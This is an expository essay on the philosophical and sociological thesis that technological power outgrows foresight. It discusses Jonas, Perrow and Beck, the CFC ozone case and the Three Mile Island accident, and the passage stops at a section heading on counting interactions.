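# The thesis that technological power outgrows foresight

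## What it means for power to outgrow foresight

Since the early 1970s, some philosophers and sociologists have argued that modern technology lets people cause more than they can predict, and that the gap widens as the technology improves. Hans Jonas, Charles Perrow and Ulrich Beck each made a distinct version of the argument, starting from different worries and blaming different things. The thesis is therefore several related claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

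In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Jonas (1972) warned a congress of learned societies in religion of an "excess of our power to act over our power to foresee". He was worried partly about ecology, because people had discovered how easily they could damage the biosphere only after they had damaged it. He was also worried about powers that biologists and doctors had barely begun to acquire, such as extending life, controlling behaviour with drugs or implanted electrodes, and redesigning future people genetically.

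Perrow began studying accidents after a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost its cooling on 28 March 1979 and much of its core melted. A US government commission asked Perrow, a sociologist, to help investigate. He agreed, although he had never thought about industrial accidents before, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*. *Charles Perrow CV* lists his background paper for the commission as "TMI--A Normal Accident", and the phrase became the title of his 1984 book, *Normal accidents*. In the book he set out to build a theory of accidents because he had found no coherent one in engineering or social science.

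In the sociological study *Risk Society*, first published in German in 1986, Beck (1992) was mainly worried about radioactivity and about toxins in air, water and food, which harm people who cannot perceive them. The Chernobyl reactor disaster happened the same year but did not prompt the book. Metzler (2010), in *Demokratisierung des Risikos?*, recounts that Beck added a second preface about it shortly before printing. That preface placed Chernobyl last in a series of catastrophes that included Three Mile Island, which Beck called Harrisburg after the nearby city.

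Perrow, Jonas and Beck are concerned with different harms. Ohio University's *Book Review Normal Accidents* points out that Perrow deliberately left out the main damage from burning fossil fuels, because that damage is diffuse and happens by design. Diffuse damage of this kind is close to the centre of Jonas's and Beck's concerns.

### Power, foresight and missed consequences

Technological power is the range of effects that an actor can bring about. Those effects vary in size, spread, duration and irreversibility, and the four need not grow together. A large dam floods a valley, but its owners can drain the reservoir. A persistent pesticide may do little in any one field and still reach another continent. Beck mentions the DDT that researchers found in Antarctic penguins.

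Foresight is the ability to predict the consequences of an action, including side effects, before acting. Jonas's complaint was broader. In the sentence that contains his famous phrase, he also says that power exceeds the ability to evaluate and to judge. One of his examples shows why this is a separate problem. A government might predict quite accurately how a drug would affect schoolchildren's willingness to learn and still not know whether it should hand the drug out, and more accurate prediction would not help it decide.

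Whether a society foresees a harm also depends on whose knowledge counts. In their introduction to the English edition of Beck's book, Scott Lash and Brian Wynne describe a dispute over herbicides in Britain. Farm workers said that the chemicals were making them ill. The government consulted its Pesticides Advisory Committee, which consisted largely of toxicologists and found no risk. When pressed again, the committee added that there was no risk as long as the herbicide was made and used under the correct conditions. The workers knew from experience that instructions got lost, that protective clothing was often inadequate and that people sprayed in the wrong weather because the job had to get done. They could therefore have predicted any harm from careless spraying, which the committee's model left out.

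With that in mind, it helps to separate three ways in which a consequence can catch people out.

An unforeseen consequence is an effect that nobody predicted, though it might have been predictable. For example, a couple plants a willow beside their house, and ten years later its roots break into the drain. They didn't foresee this, though any gardener could have warned them.

An unforeseeable consequence is one that nobody could have predicted with the knowledge and methods of the time. For example, if a mother threw out her son's old comic books in 1955, nobody she asked could have told her that collectors would pay a fortune for the same issues decades later.

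A disregarded consequence is an effect that someone predicted but the people in charge ignored, denied or accepted. For example, a mechanic tells a driver that his tyres are worn, but the driver puts off replacing them and skids in the first hard rain.

The remedies also differ. The couple needed to ask more questions. The mother could have protected herself only by being slow to do things she could not undo. The driver had all the foresight he needed, so his skid is no evidence that power has outgrown foresight. This matters for the thesis because people who have disregarded a warning have every reason to say afterwards that nobody could have known. Beck thinks industrial societies do this routinely, and that the phrase "latent side effect" serves as a kind of licence for it. If he is right, a list of technology's nasty surprises will include a fair number of harms that people had been warned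 about.

### Four readings of "outgrow"

Jonas accepts that people now see further ahead than they once did. He writes that the duty to a distant posterity arose "only with our novel powers and range of prescience". In his account, people of earlier ages predicted little, but this hardly mattered because their actions did not reach far either. The claim is therefore that power has grown more than foresight. This comparison cannot be made numerically, because power and foresight have no common unit.

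What one can compare, at least in principle, is how much slips through. The thesis then has at least four readings:

1. The number of unforeseen effects rises.
2. Their share of all effects rises.
3. The expected harm from them rises, where expected harm means each possible harm multiplied by its probability, all added together.
4. The worst harm that they could possibly do rises.

People tend to slide between these, and they can come apart. Let N be the number of effects that a society's technology has, and f the share of them that somebody foresees. The number of unforeseen effects is then

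U = N(1 − f)

As an invented example, suppose N grows from 100 to 1,000 while f improves from 90% to 96%. The share missed falls from 10% to 4%, but the number missed rises from 10 to 40. To keep the number missed at 10 while N grew tenfold, f would have had to reach 99%.

Counting harm complicates the comparison further. Suppose that the ten early surprises do an average of 5 units of harm each, and that none could do more than 100. Of the forty later ones, suppose that thirty-nine are minor and do 30 units in total, while the last has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing 10,000, which adds 10 to the expected total.

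| Invented example | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| All effects (N) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share foreseen (f) | 90% | 96% |
| Number unforeseen (U) | 10 | 40 |
| Share unforeseen | 10% | 4% |
| Expected harm from unforeseen effects | 50 | 40 |
| Worst possible harm from one of them | 100 | 10,000 |

In this world, the claim that power has outgrown foresight is true of the number of unforeseen effects and the worst case, but false of the share of effects that are unforeseen and the expected harm. Other combinations are just as easy to construct. A society that gave up most of its machinery and foresaw 80% of its 20 remaining effects would miss only four effects, but that is a larger share than in either column of the table.

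*Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on Perrow's theory, describes something like the first pattern. Many hazardous systems were initially prone to accidents that nobody could anticipate, and people found simpler or more forgiving arrangements for almost all of them. Meanwhile, the number and scale of risky systems increased. Both trends could be real at the same time.

The same entry describes a case where actual and possible harm differed. In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted seventeen releases in the United States over twenty years that had the same catastrophic potential. Each time, the other conditions for a catastrophe were missing, such as a crowded neighbourhood downwind with no warning. Someone who considered only the harm those releases did would find the situation tolerable,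 but someone who considered the harm they could have done would not. Beck describes the dispute over nuclear power in much the same terms. Safety studies estimated the probability of an accident, and opponents replied that any probability is too high when one accident means annihilation. Better data on accident rates would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides were defending different readings.

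The worst-case reading seems the closest of the four to what moved all three authors. Its weakness is that the worst possible harm can rise while foresight stays intact. The people who built hydrogen bombs knew well what the bombs would do to a city. To be about foresight, this reading has to cover only harms that nobody foresaw, and nobody can set a firm upper limit on those in advance. Jonas more or less accepts this when he says that the one thing we can really know about such remote effects is how extreme they are. Their extremity may be a reason for restraint, but it is hard to see how anyone could measure it.

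The first two readings are also hard to measure. A poisoned river can be counted as one effect or as one effect for every species in it, and the choice changes both U and f. N also includes effects that nobody has discovered yet. DDT had reached Antarctic penguins before anyone looked for it there, so its discovery added one to the tally of unforeseen consequences without any change in Antarctica. The record of surprises would grow if power were outgrowing foresight, but it would also grow if chemists were getting better instruments.

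### Merton's earlier account

The idea that actions have consequences nobody planned is older than any of these authors. The modern discussion usually starts with a 1936 paper by the American sociologist Robert Merton on the unanticipated consequences of social action. Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, reports that scholars almost unanimously credit it with launching the sociological debate. Merton asked what stops people from correctly anticipating the consequences of their actions, and he gave five sources: ignorance, error, the pull of immediate interest, basic values, and predictions that change what they predict.

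A town council that widens a road to relieve congestion could run into all of them. It may not know how many drivers currently avoid the road (ignorance), or it may assume that this road will behave like the last one it widened (error). The mayor may want the work finished before the election and so never ask what else the road will do (immediate interest, which Merton called imperious). The councillors may believe that a decent town builds roads and that weighing the results is beside the point (basic values). And when the council announces that traffic will flow freely from June, drivers who hear this may switch to the widened road and fill it.

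A council could make any of these five mistakes with shovels or with earthmovers, though with shovels it would do less damage. Merton's account could therefore hold in every century without the gap between power and foresight ever widening. Jonas, Perrow and Beck add the claim that the problem grows with power, and each needs a mechanism to explain why it would.

Jonas argues that the effects of technology spread, last and accumulate, so each generation acts in conditions for which past experience is a poor guide. Ignorance therefore returns with each generation. Perrow is concerned with systems so complex that small failures combine in ways no designer could anticipate, which makes some accidents a result of the design itself. Mica's summary of Merton lists complexity next to ignorance, so the earlier tradition already contained the beginnings of this idea. Beck is closest to Merton's point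 about interest, but extends it from a mayor to whole industries and ministries that produce risks and then deny them.

The claim about growth is empirical, and the three founding texts offer less evidence for it than their confident tone suggests. Jonas argues from examples and from the history of ethics. Beck says in his preface that his book does not follow the methods of empirical social research at all, and Metzler finds its empirical basis often vague. Perrow offers the most evidence, with detailed accounts of accidents in many industries. But although case studies can explain how individual surprises came about, they can't show that surprises are becoming more common unless someone also counts the systems that ran without one.

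## Hans Jonas on effects that spread, last and accumulate

Jonas builds his 1972 argument on a contrast with antiquity, and his main witness is a chorus from Sophocles' play *Antigone*. The chorus marvels at people who cross the winter sea, net birds and fish, and wear away the Earth with their ploughs year after year. Yet it also calls the Earth "deathless" and "unwearied". Jonas thinks this is how people understood their power for most of history: they could take a great deal from nature without doing it any lasting harm. He argues that modern technology has made this picture false, in roughly these steps:

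1. In earlier times, actions had a short reach. They mainly affected people who lived nearby at the same time, and nature as a whole absorbed the rest.
2. Short foresight was therefore enough. People left remote consequences to "chance, fate or providence", and nobody held a person responsible for the unintended later effects of a well-considered act.
3. Modern technology has effects that spread widely and last a long time, even when its users have only immediate aims. Many of these effects are irreversible.
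4. The effects add up, so each later action takes place in conditions that earlier actions have changed.
5. People therefore keep entering situations without precedent, in which past experience does not help them.
6. To act responsibly in such situations, they would need knowledge on the same scale as the effects. But predictive knowledge falls behind the technical knowledge that gives them their power.
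7. The result is the excess of power over foresight that Jonas warned his audience about.

Wide and lasting effects increase the amount that people have to foresee. Accumulation is worse because it also makes experience, their main means of foresight, less reliable. Suppose a skipper has fished one bay for thirty years and knows how the fish recover after a good season. Then a fleet of trawlers takes most of the adult fish. Her knowledge was sound, but it came from a bay full of fish, so she can no longer rely on it to predict how they will recover.

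Jonas goes too far when he calls the lessons of experience "powerless" in such conditions, because some effects accumulate predictably. A cook who adds a spoonful of salt to the same pot every day can say how salty it will be next week. Experience fails when the build-up changes how the system responds, for example when the remaining fish are too few to spawn. Jonas's argument depends on this second kind of accumulation, and he doesn't show how common it is.

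Kant held that a person with no experience of the world, who could not anticipate what might happen in it, could still know how to act well. Jonas thinks this was reasonable while actions had a short reach, but that people whose actions reach far have a duty to find out what the effects will be. Since he believes they can't find out enough, he adds a duty to recognise their ignorance and to hold back because of it.

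### Why prediction needs more science than invention

In a 1972 address, Jonas said that prediction lags behind invention, but he did little to explain why. He later developed the address into a book, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984 as *The Imperative of Responsibility*. He explains the lag in its second chapter.

Technology depends on prediction, because an engineer has to know that the machine will work. Jonas argues that knowledge good enough for these short-range predictions is not good enough for long-range ones. He gives three reasons. Society and the biosphere involve too many interacting factors to calculate, even with a computer. Human beings are unfathomable and full of surprises. And nobody can predict future inventions, which will change what present ones do.

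The designers of the car, for example, needed to understand engines, brakes and steering, all of which they could test on a track. Track tests could not show them what cars would do to towns over fifty years. To predict that, they would have needed to know how wages would change, where people would want to live and what else they would invent.

Jonas also argues that predicting technology's remote effects would take a higher level of science than technology itself uses. Since technology already uses the best science available, the necessary knowledge does not yet exist. This would make foresight lag behind technology systematically, because any advance in science that helped forecasters would also help inventors.

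This step has a gap, because many devices use science that is far from the best available, so a society may well know more than it needed to build them. A prediction can also be useful without being complete. Jonas is right that nobody could have calculated everything the car would do, but a forecaster concerned with one harm may need only a few facts. The history of one group of chemicals shows how hard such facts can be to get and how useful a few of them can be.

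### What people could have known about chlorofluorocarbons

In the 1920s, household refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 a team led by the chemist Thomas Midgley at General Motors found a substitute among the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. The new gas did not burn and was not poisonous, which Midgley demonstrated in 1930 by inhaling some in front of an audience of chemists and blowing out a candle with it. CFCs are an example of what Jonas, in *Seventeenth Century and After*, called "substances which nature never knew", which chemists had come to make.

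Midgley almost certainly could not have known that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Scientists were only beginning to understand how ozone forms high in the atmosphere, and nobody had worked out what chlorine would do to it there. In the terms of the previous section, the consequence was unforeseeable. But Midgley's team did know that the gas hardly reacted with anything, because they wanted it for that property. They could have asked where such a gas would end up if nothing near the ground destroyed it. Nobody could have answered, but they would at least have learned that they didn't know. Jonas seems to want people to recognise this sort of ignorance.

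By the early 1970s, industry was making hundreds of thousands of tonnes of CFCs a year for refrigerators, spray cans and foams. The British scientist James Lovelock measured one of them in the air across the Atlantic, far from any factory. In a 1973 paper, he and his colleagues concluded that the gas posed no conceivable hazard. At the concentrations they found, it would not have harmed anyone who breathed it.

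Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what eventually happened to the gas. They published their answer in *Nature* in 1974. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) then takes part in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys a molecule of ozone (O₃). The second releases the chlorine atom, which can repeat the cycle many thousands of times. This danger was first foreseen in 1974. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but many other uses of CFCs continued.

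Eleven years after the prediction, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay in October, the Antarctic spring, had fallen by more than a third. The standard calculations at the time predicted a gradual worldwide loss of a few per cent. They covered reactions between gases but left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles, which form in the extreme cold of the polar winter and help to turn chlorine into its destructive form. Observers already knew that these clouds existed, so it is hard to say whether the ozone hole was unforeseeable or whether nobody had connected the known facts. Either way, Molina and Rowland had been right about the danger, but other scientists had badly misjudged its size and location, which is good evidence for Jonas's point about complexity.

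Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established why the ozone hole formed. At first the treaty only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, but amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a phase-out. Some of the substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons, don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. This was foreseeable, because scientists had known since 1975 that CFCs themselves trap heat. Governments accepted that side effect for decades and agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons only in 2016.

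In a 2022 assessment for the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries kept to their policies. The Antarctic recovery would then come about 138 years after Midgley's team found its refrigerant.

The case supports Jonas on spread, duration and accumulation. It doesn't support him on irreversibility, because 138 years is not forever. It also counts against his claim that experience is powerless. Around 1971, a dispute about supersonic airliners had led chemists to study how nitrogen oxides in exhaust might destroy ozone through a similar cycle. Molina and Rowland could draw on that work, so worry about one technology helped them predict the effects of another.

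### Günther Anders and the failure of imagination

The philosopher Günther Anders, who like Jonas had studied with Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger in the 1920s, described a related gap sixteen years before Jonas's address. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (The Obsolescence of Human Beings, 1956), he argued that people can make far more than they can imagine or feel. He called this the Promethean gap, after the Titan in Greek myth who stole fire for humanity. His main example was the atomic bomb. He observed that people can kill thousands but can picture perhaps ten of the dead and mourn one at most.

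Jonas's gap is mainly one of prediction, and either his gap or Anders's can occur without the other. A physicist who calculates that a bomb will kill 200,000 people has foreseen the result, so Jonas's gap is absent. Anders's gap is at its widest, because the physicist can write down the number without feeling alarm. Midgley was in the opposite position. He might have felt appropriate alarm if someone had shown him the damage his refrigerant would do, but nobody could have shown him.

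Better science could narrow Jonas's gap but not Anders's. Anders wanted people to train their moral imagination. He had a simpler reason than Jonas for thinking the gap would grow: production keeps increasing, while the human capacity for feeling stays more or less the same.

By 1979 Jonas had taken up much of this concern. In the second chapter of his book of that year, he says that people who care about the future have a duty to form an idea of technology's remote effects, and another to summon a feeling that fits the idea. The feeling won't come by itself. Hobbes could build a theory on the fear of violent death because people already have that fear. The fate of strangers who are not yet born doesn't frighten people in the same way, so Jonas thinks they have to train themselves to fear it.

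He calls the use of such fear for moral discovery the "heuristics of fear". He argues that people recognise evils more readily than goods. Someone who has never been ill may give no thought to health, and he thinks people similarly learn what they value about humanity when they imagine losing it. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) stresses in *The Heuristics of Fear* that Jonas does not base morality on fear. Jonas regards fear as an "extremely useful first word" in the search for what is good, but bases the duty itself on a theory about the value of life.

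### Why the bad prognosis comes first

Jonas thinks merely possible effects are enough for discovering what matters, and he recommends fiction such as Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* for the purpose. Politics is harder, because if a disaster is only possible, other outcomes are possible too, and everyone can pick the forecast that suits their interests. They can also say that nobody knows enough to justify giving up a definite benefit. Jonas fears that even the best principles would then go unused until it was too late.

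Jonas therefore proposes that people facing this uncertainty should listen more to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of salvation. *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1* (Gabriel, 2018), a handout for students in Vienna, reproduces the German wording of this rule. Jonas defends the rule on three grounds.

One ground is that there are many ways to miss a target and only one way to hit it. Evolution works in small steps and can tolerate countless misses. Technology compresses many small steps into a few enormous ones, which leaves little time to correct mistakes. Another ground is momentum. People choose the first step freely, but it constrains all the later ones, so they need to be most careful at the beginning. The last ground is that human beings have inherited something of supreme value, including the ability to judge what is good at all, and no improvement could be worth the risk of losing it.

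This last ground separates Jonas's rule from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose that a project has a probability p of ending humanity, which would be a loss of L, and otherwise brings a gain of G. An analyst who compares expected values approves the project when

(1 − p)G > pL

With a probability p of one in a thousand and a loss L of 10,000 units, the expected loss is 10, so a gain of 20 easily outweighs it. Jonas would refuse this project even if the gain were 20,000, because he does not measure humanity's existence in the same units as a project's gains.

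If no gain can outweigh the danger, the decision about a project depends on which dangers count, and a pessimistic enough person can connect almost any project with the end of the world. Jonas sees this problem and says that the possibility of disaster must be well founded enough to differ from a mere phobia, but he does not say how well founded that is.

### Sunstein's objection

Some scholars credit Jonas with formulating the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against serious dangers before they have proof. Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, thinks this claim needs qualifying because it involves two kinds of precaution. The best-known official version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, covers threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone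 cost-effective measures. It therefore applies to many more dangers than Jonas's rule but requires much less in each case. CFCs fell within its scope, although the ozone losses scientists were forecasting in the early 1980s did not threaten human existence.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked the stronger forms of the principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005), mainly because inaction carries risks too. Keeping a new drug off the market for five more years of tests protects patients from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. A government that closes its nuclear power stations may burn more coal. A principle that forbids every step with a risk of serious harm would forbid both the drug and the delay. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they pay attention to some risks and overlook others, usually depending on which disaster they remember best.

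Jonas could reply that his rule covers only matters with what he calls apocalyptic potential. The drug has none, so the regulator can weigh lives against lives in the usual way. Sunstein accepts a special principle for catastrophic risks whose probabilities nobody can estimate, so the two are closer on the most extreme cases than they first appear.

The reply works best if the rule covers only human extinction, but Jonas wants it to cover more. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes him as saying that nobody may ever gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole". A drug that kept everyone content might leave humanity's existence safe and still, for Jonas, threaten its essence, yet plenty of people would call it a blessing. Almost everyone recognises extinction as bad, but with threats to humanity's essence, people would first have to agree on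 which forecast was the bad one.

A further difficulty arises when both courses could end in catastrophe. If a society gives up a dangerous technology that it would later have needed to deflect an asteroid, it has avoided one threat to its existence by accepting another. In another passage in the handout, Jonas says that averting the greatest evil can sometimes justify staking everything, while merely improving on what people already have never can. Gabriel gives this passage the heading "Technischer Meliorismus rechtfertigt keinen totalen Einsatz" (roughly, "technical improvement justifies no total stake"). The distinction is useful against reckless optimists, but less useful to two people who fear different disasters, because they would have to go back to comparing probabilities.

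The rule also makes the forecasters' record hard to judge. As Franzini Tibaldeo notes, Jonas thinks that people prophesy doom to prevent it. If others listen and the disaster does not happen, the prophet looks foolish. A simple count of gloomy forecasts that did not come true would therefore be unfair to Jonas, although some of those disasters were never going to happen.

### Older harms and an unmeasured lag

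Jonas's weakest step is his claim that human action once had only a short reach. Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand in about the thirteenth century and, without engines or chemistry, wiped out every species of moa, a group of large flightless birds, within roughly two hundred years. That loss is more permanent than the damage to the ozone layer, because a treaty can't reverse an extinction. In ancient Mesopotamia, irrigation gradually filled the soil with salt, although historians dispute how much this contributed to the decline of the cities. Each season's watering left the next generation with slightly worse land, which is the kind of accumulation Jonas considers modern.

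Jonas might answer that he was describing how people saw themselves. He does write that man's inroads into nature were superficial "as seen by himself", and a chorus from *Antigone* is reasonable evidence for that, but not for what ploughs and nets did to nature. His argument depends on the inroads really having been superficial, because he says that short foresight was adequate to the power people had. If people were exterminating species without noticing, their foresight was already inadequate.

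The remaining difference between modern and earlier technology is one of degree, though a large one. The moa hunters wiped out the birds on one group of islands, while CFCs from factories in a few countries thinned the ozone over every continent within about fifty years. Jonas is right that nobody in the thirteenth century could have done that, but he is less convincing when he suggests that the gap between power and foresight is new.

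The other weakness is that Jonas never measures the lag. The 46 years between the discovery of the CFC refrigerant and the prediction of its harm are only one interval, from a case that became famous because the surprise was so bad. A fair test would need a record of forecasts from different periods, including forecasts about substances that turned out to be harmless.

The reasoning in his second chapter does not solve this problem. If inventors use the best knowledge available and prediction always needs more, then prediction fell short in the Mesopotamian irrigation works just as it did in Midgley's laboratory. That would explain why there is a gap between power and foresight in every period, but not why it should widen. To explain the widening, Jonas has to rely on the growing reach of technology and on the assumption that foresight has not kept up.

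## Charles Perrow on accidents built into complex systems

Jonas worried about effects that take decades to appear, often far from anyone who might have expected them. Perrow was interested in an accident that took a few hours, inside a machine that people had designed down to the last valve. Yet for more than two hours, the operators at Three Mile Island did not know that the reactor's cooling water was draining away. Perrow thinks the parts of some systems are connected in ways that make such surprises inevitable. His explanation does not depend on long time spans or gaps in basic science.

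### The accident at Three Mile Island

The plant had two separate loops of water. High-pressure water in the first loop carried heat out of the reactor core. In the steam generators, this heat boiled the water in the second loop, and the steam drove a turbine. The first loop also had a tank called the pressurizer, which normally held water with a layer of steam on top. Because steam compresses easily, it protected the pipes from shocks.

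Early on 28 March 1979, a crew was clearing a blockage in one of the machines that purify the water in the second loop. Perhaps a cupful of water had leaked into the air system that controlled the machines' valves, and this leak probably set off the accident. According to the President's Commission's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the first pump stopped 36 seconds after 4 a.m.

With no water reaching the steam generators, heat built up in the first loop and the pressure rose. A relief valve on the pressurizer opened to let out steam and water. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. The designers had intended all of this. But radioactive material in the core kept giving off heat, at first about 6 per cent as much as before the shutdown, and the plant still had to remove it.

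Perrow counts four failures, all within the first thirteen seconds:

1. The pumps that supplied the steam generators stopped.
2. Emergency pumps started in their place, but closed valves blocked the water. Workers had closed these valves for a test two days earlier and may never have reopened them.
3. The relief valve stuck open when it should have closed, so water kept escaping from the first loop.
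4. The indicator light for the relief valve made it look closed. The light depended on the signal sent to the valve, whatever the valve then did.

According to *Accidents, Normal*, the operators could easily have handled any of the four failures on its own, and three of them had happened before. The fourth involved the indicator, which the company had installed after the same valve failed earlier.

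An operator saw that the emergency pumps were running but missed the two lights showing that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights. About a hundred alarms went off within minutes. Craig Faust, one of the operators, told the Commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

Two minutes into the accident, the pressure had dropped so far that two injection pumps started automatically and poured in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The reactor needed this water, but the operators had no instrument that measured the water level in the core. They judged it from the pressurizer, where the level was high and rising, and concluded that the system had plenty of water. Their instructors had taught them never to let the pressurizer fill completely, or "go solid", because without the layer of steam they would struggle to control the pressure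 and might damage the system. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, the operator Edward Frederick turned one off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

At first, the water level in the pressurizer had risen partly because the water was heating up and expanding. After five and a half minutes, water in the core began to boil, and the steam pushed the remaining water into the pressurizer. This made the system look fuller as the shortage in the core grew worse, and the operators responded by draining off more water.

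Eight minutes into the accident, someone realised that no emergency water was getting through, and Faust opened the closed valves. The closed valves were one of Perrow's four failures, but the Commission concluded that the delay in opening them added to the confusion without significantly affecting the outcome.

Over the next two hours, the operators found an ordinary explanation for each new sign of trouble. The drain pipe below the relief valve was very hot, but it usually was, because a valve had been leaking for weeks. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* reports that temperature readings for water leaving the core exceeded the instruments' 700°F maximum after about 32 minutes, and that the operators blamed faulty instruments. The main coolant pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators followed their training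 and turned the pumps off to protect them, which stopped the forced flow of water through the core.

At 6.22 a.m. someone finally closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. *Accidents, Normal* credits a new arrival with the insight, although the witnesses gave conflicting accounts. Nobody turned the injection pumps back up for almost another hour, and by 6.48 as much as two-thirds of the core may have been above the water. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow still thought the core had escaped melting, but more than half of it had melted.

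### Whether anyone should have known

The Commission called the operators' inappropriate actions the major cause of the accident, though it also blamed their training. It thought they should have realised from the falling pressure and steady temperature that there was a leak. Perrow considered this hindsight. The readings were contradictory, some instruments were faulty, and the operators had done what their instructors taught them. Consultants to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also attributed the errors to poor equipment design, information, procedures and training.

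Perrow's best evidence is what happened afterwards. Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, told operators to leave the injection pumps running in future. A few months later, a crew at another plant followed the new instructions with dangerous results, and the instructions were revised to be closer to the old ones. Cutting the injection is right in some accidents and wrong in others, and operators may have to decide before they can tell which kind they are facing.

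Perrow also calls such accidents unforeseeable, which his own account makes hard to accept. In September 1977 the same kind of relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut the injection. Their reactor was running at only about 9 per cent of capacity, and they found the fault before it damaged the core. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox then proposed warning other plants, but their memo stalled for months in the customer service department. When a colleague asked a manager about it, the manager replied vaguely that there was no problem, and the colleague couldn't tell which problem he meant. Separately, Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had described almost the same sequence of events in a report that reached the regulator in November 1977.

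Perrow replies that utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 incident reports a year, and that people can pick out the important warning only after the accident. This is a fair defence of anyone who had to read all 2,000, but the accident was still foreseeable, because several engineers had foreseen how it could happen and their knowledge never reached the control room.

### Complexity and coupling

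Perrow distinguishes two kinds of accident. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow in a sequence that people anticipated. If a lorry's brakes fail on a hill, the crash is a component failure accident however many people it kills. In a system accident, several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated.

System accidents are rare. By the time of his book, American nuclear plants were filing roughly 3,000 reports a year. Perrow estimated that about 10 per cent of these described accidents and that 5 to 10 per cent of those were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year. He calls them "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, however seldom they happen. *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a set of extracts from the book's later edition, includes his comparison: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."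 In 1981, though, he predicted that the United States would have about sixteen more serious nuclear accidents or near accidents within five years.

Two features make a system prone to such accidents. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot easily see or understand. Perrow's example is the oil tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, whose cargo and engines were close together but not meant to be connected. The ship scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi, and the gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, warmed up, leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, evaporated and exploded.

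Interactions are linear when people expect them or can at least see them coming, as when one worker on an assembly line passes a part to the next. Most interactions are linear even in complex systems. In a system prone to system accidents, the share might be 90 per cent instead of 99 per cent. Perrow says linear systems can also make advanced products, such as fighter aircraft, while he counts universities as complex.

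A tightly coupled system has little slack. Its processes cannot be delayed, its steps have a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and substitutes are available only if the designers provided them. A hot reactor core, for example, needs cooling immediately, whereas a university can find another lecturer when one falls ill.

Perrow combines the two features in a chart, with systems such as these in its four cells:

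| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line | Mine |

When a machine on an assembly line breaks, everyone can see what is wrong and the manager can stop the line. In a mine, gas can move through the tunnels in ways nobody expects, but there is usually a way to close off the affected area. When a dam starts to give way, there may be no time to react, but engineers can prepare because they know what the water will do. In a nuclear plant, operators may have only minutes to respond to a failure that takes hours to understand.

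Only the last combination makes a system accident likely to get out of control, but the other systems can still be deadly. In 1972 a small industrial dam at Buffalo Creek in West Virginia failed and destroyed a whole community. *Accidents, Normal* does not count even Bhopal or Chernobyl as system accidents, because both resulted from large, avoidable mistakes. The two features may also be less separate than the chart suggests, since *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* argues that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity.

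### Why more control and more safeguards may not help

Complexity and coupling call for opposite kinds of organisation. When failures spread quickly, operators need to respond immediately and in coordination, which favours central control and rehearsed procedures. When failures interact in ways that are hard to understand, the people closest to the equipment need freedom to investigate and depart from the manual. Managers of a dam can centralise and managers of a mine can delegate, but managers of a nuclear plant need to do both. At Three Mile Island, the rule against going solid led the operators to respond quickly to the wrong problem. But operators free to ignore the rules whenever readings looked odd could have done equal harm on another day. Perrow discussed this dilemma at length and concluded that "we could not find a way to have both".

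Every safeguard added to a system is another part that can fail. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, the builders added a piece of zirconium sheet because a safety committee insisted on it. The flow of coolant tore the sheet loose, it blocked the coolant's path, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow classes this as a component failure accident, although the component was there only for safety. According to the publisher's summary of Perrow's book, tests of a new safety system helped cause the larger disaster at Chernobyl.

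Perrow also describes a false alarm at NORAD, the North American air defence command. Its equipment constantly sent test messages to confirm that the lines to other command posts worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, except that they gave the number of missiles as zero. When a 46-cent chip failed, it changed the zero to a two, and bomber crews started their engines. The test messages had created a new way to raise a false alarm. But staff could dismiss it within three minutes because the satellites and radars, another layer of redundancy, showed no missiles. Perrow's examples show that safeguards can cause accidents, but not that they cause more than they prevent.

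### Counting possible interactions

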